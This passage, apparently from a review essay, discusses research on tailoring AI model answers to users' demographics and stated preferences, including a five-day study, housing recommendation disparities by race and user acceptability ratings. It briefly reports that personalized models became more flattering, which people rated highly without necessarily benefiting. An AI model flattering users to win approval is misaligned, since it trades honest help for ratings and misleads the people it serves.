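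Knowing someone's age, gender and job may be a poor substitute for knowing what they like. People gave models an average rating of 52 out of 100 when the prompt contained only demographics, and 59 when it also contained a preference summary. The generic model also averaged about 59. Length could have affected these ratings too.

The personal component added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to training on everyone's ratings. The trained models' answers were also more flattering and more like a friend's. People favored both traits, so their preference for an answer doesn't show that they benefited from it.

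*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) followed people for longer, with 992 participants discussing relationships with a model on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received a summary of a long personal questionnaire. For another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and for a control group it had no personal information.

Participants noticed the personalization, but they didn't find the model more useful, competent or appropriate, or feel closer to it. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to have too much information about them. That can't explain the memory group's result, because its model had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. The model did have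 instructions on how to personalize, which may have changed its answers. The gap narrowed over the five days, particularly for the questionnaire group.

Personal information may still be useful for recommendations despite these results. Someone discussing a friendship can explain everything relevant in the conversation, but a short request for payroll software may leave out the country. The models in *Tailored to you* also had instructions not to guess attributes that participants hadn't stated, so the study doesn't cover inferred identity.

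### Helping without guessing

The case for tailoring recommendations to identity is strongest where the default answer already suits some people better than others. When White users stated their race, the mean White share of the neighbourhoods recommended to them rose only from 45.0% to 45.8%. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that White users get much the same service whether or not they mention race, while others have to reveal more to get a list that fits them. If recommendations didn't depend on who is asking, that difference would remain, and users would also miss useful help, such as software that works in their country.

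However, an accurate belief about a group can still be wrong for many of its members. Suppose 70% of solo founders want free software. A model that recommends only free products to every solo founder will serve the other 30% badly, and they may never learn that it left out the paid ones. Assumptions about race can do more harm when the recommendation is about housing. American lenders and landlords long kept minority groups out of certain areas, and a model that guesses where a Black user wants to live could reinforce the resulting segregation.

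Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the user's wishes are unclear. The model has options between guessing and ignoring the user. It could recommend three free products and two paid ones, and say that it assumed a small budget. For a bigger decision, such as where to study, it could ask whether the student wants background to count. Participants in *PRISM-X* would probably welcome this. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on what users say they want or how they rate answers at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer what users want from sources such as demographics or chat history.
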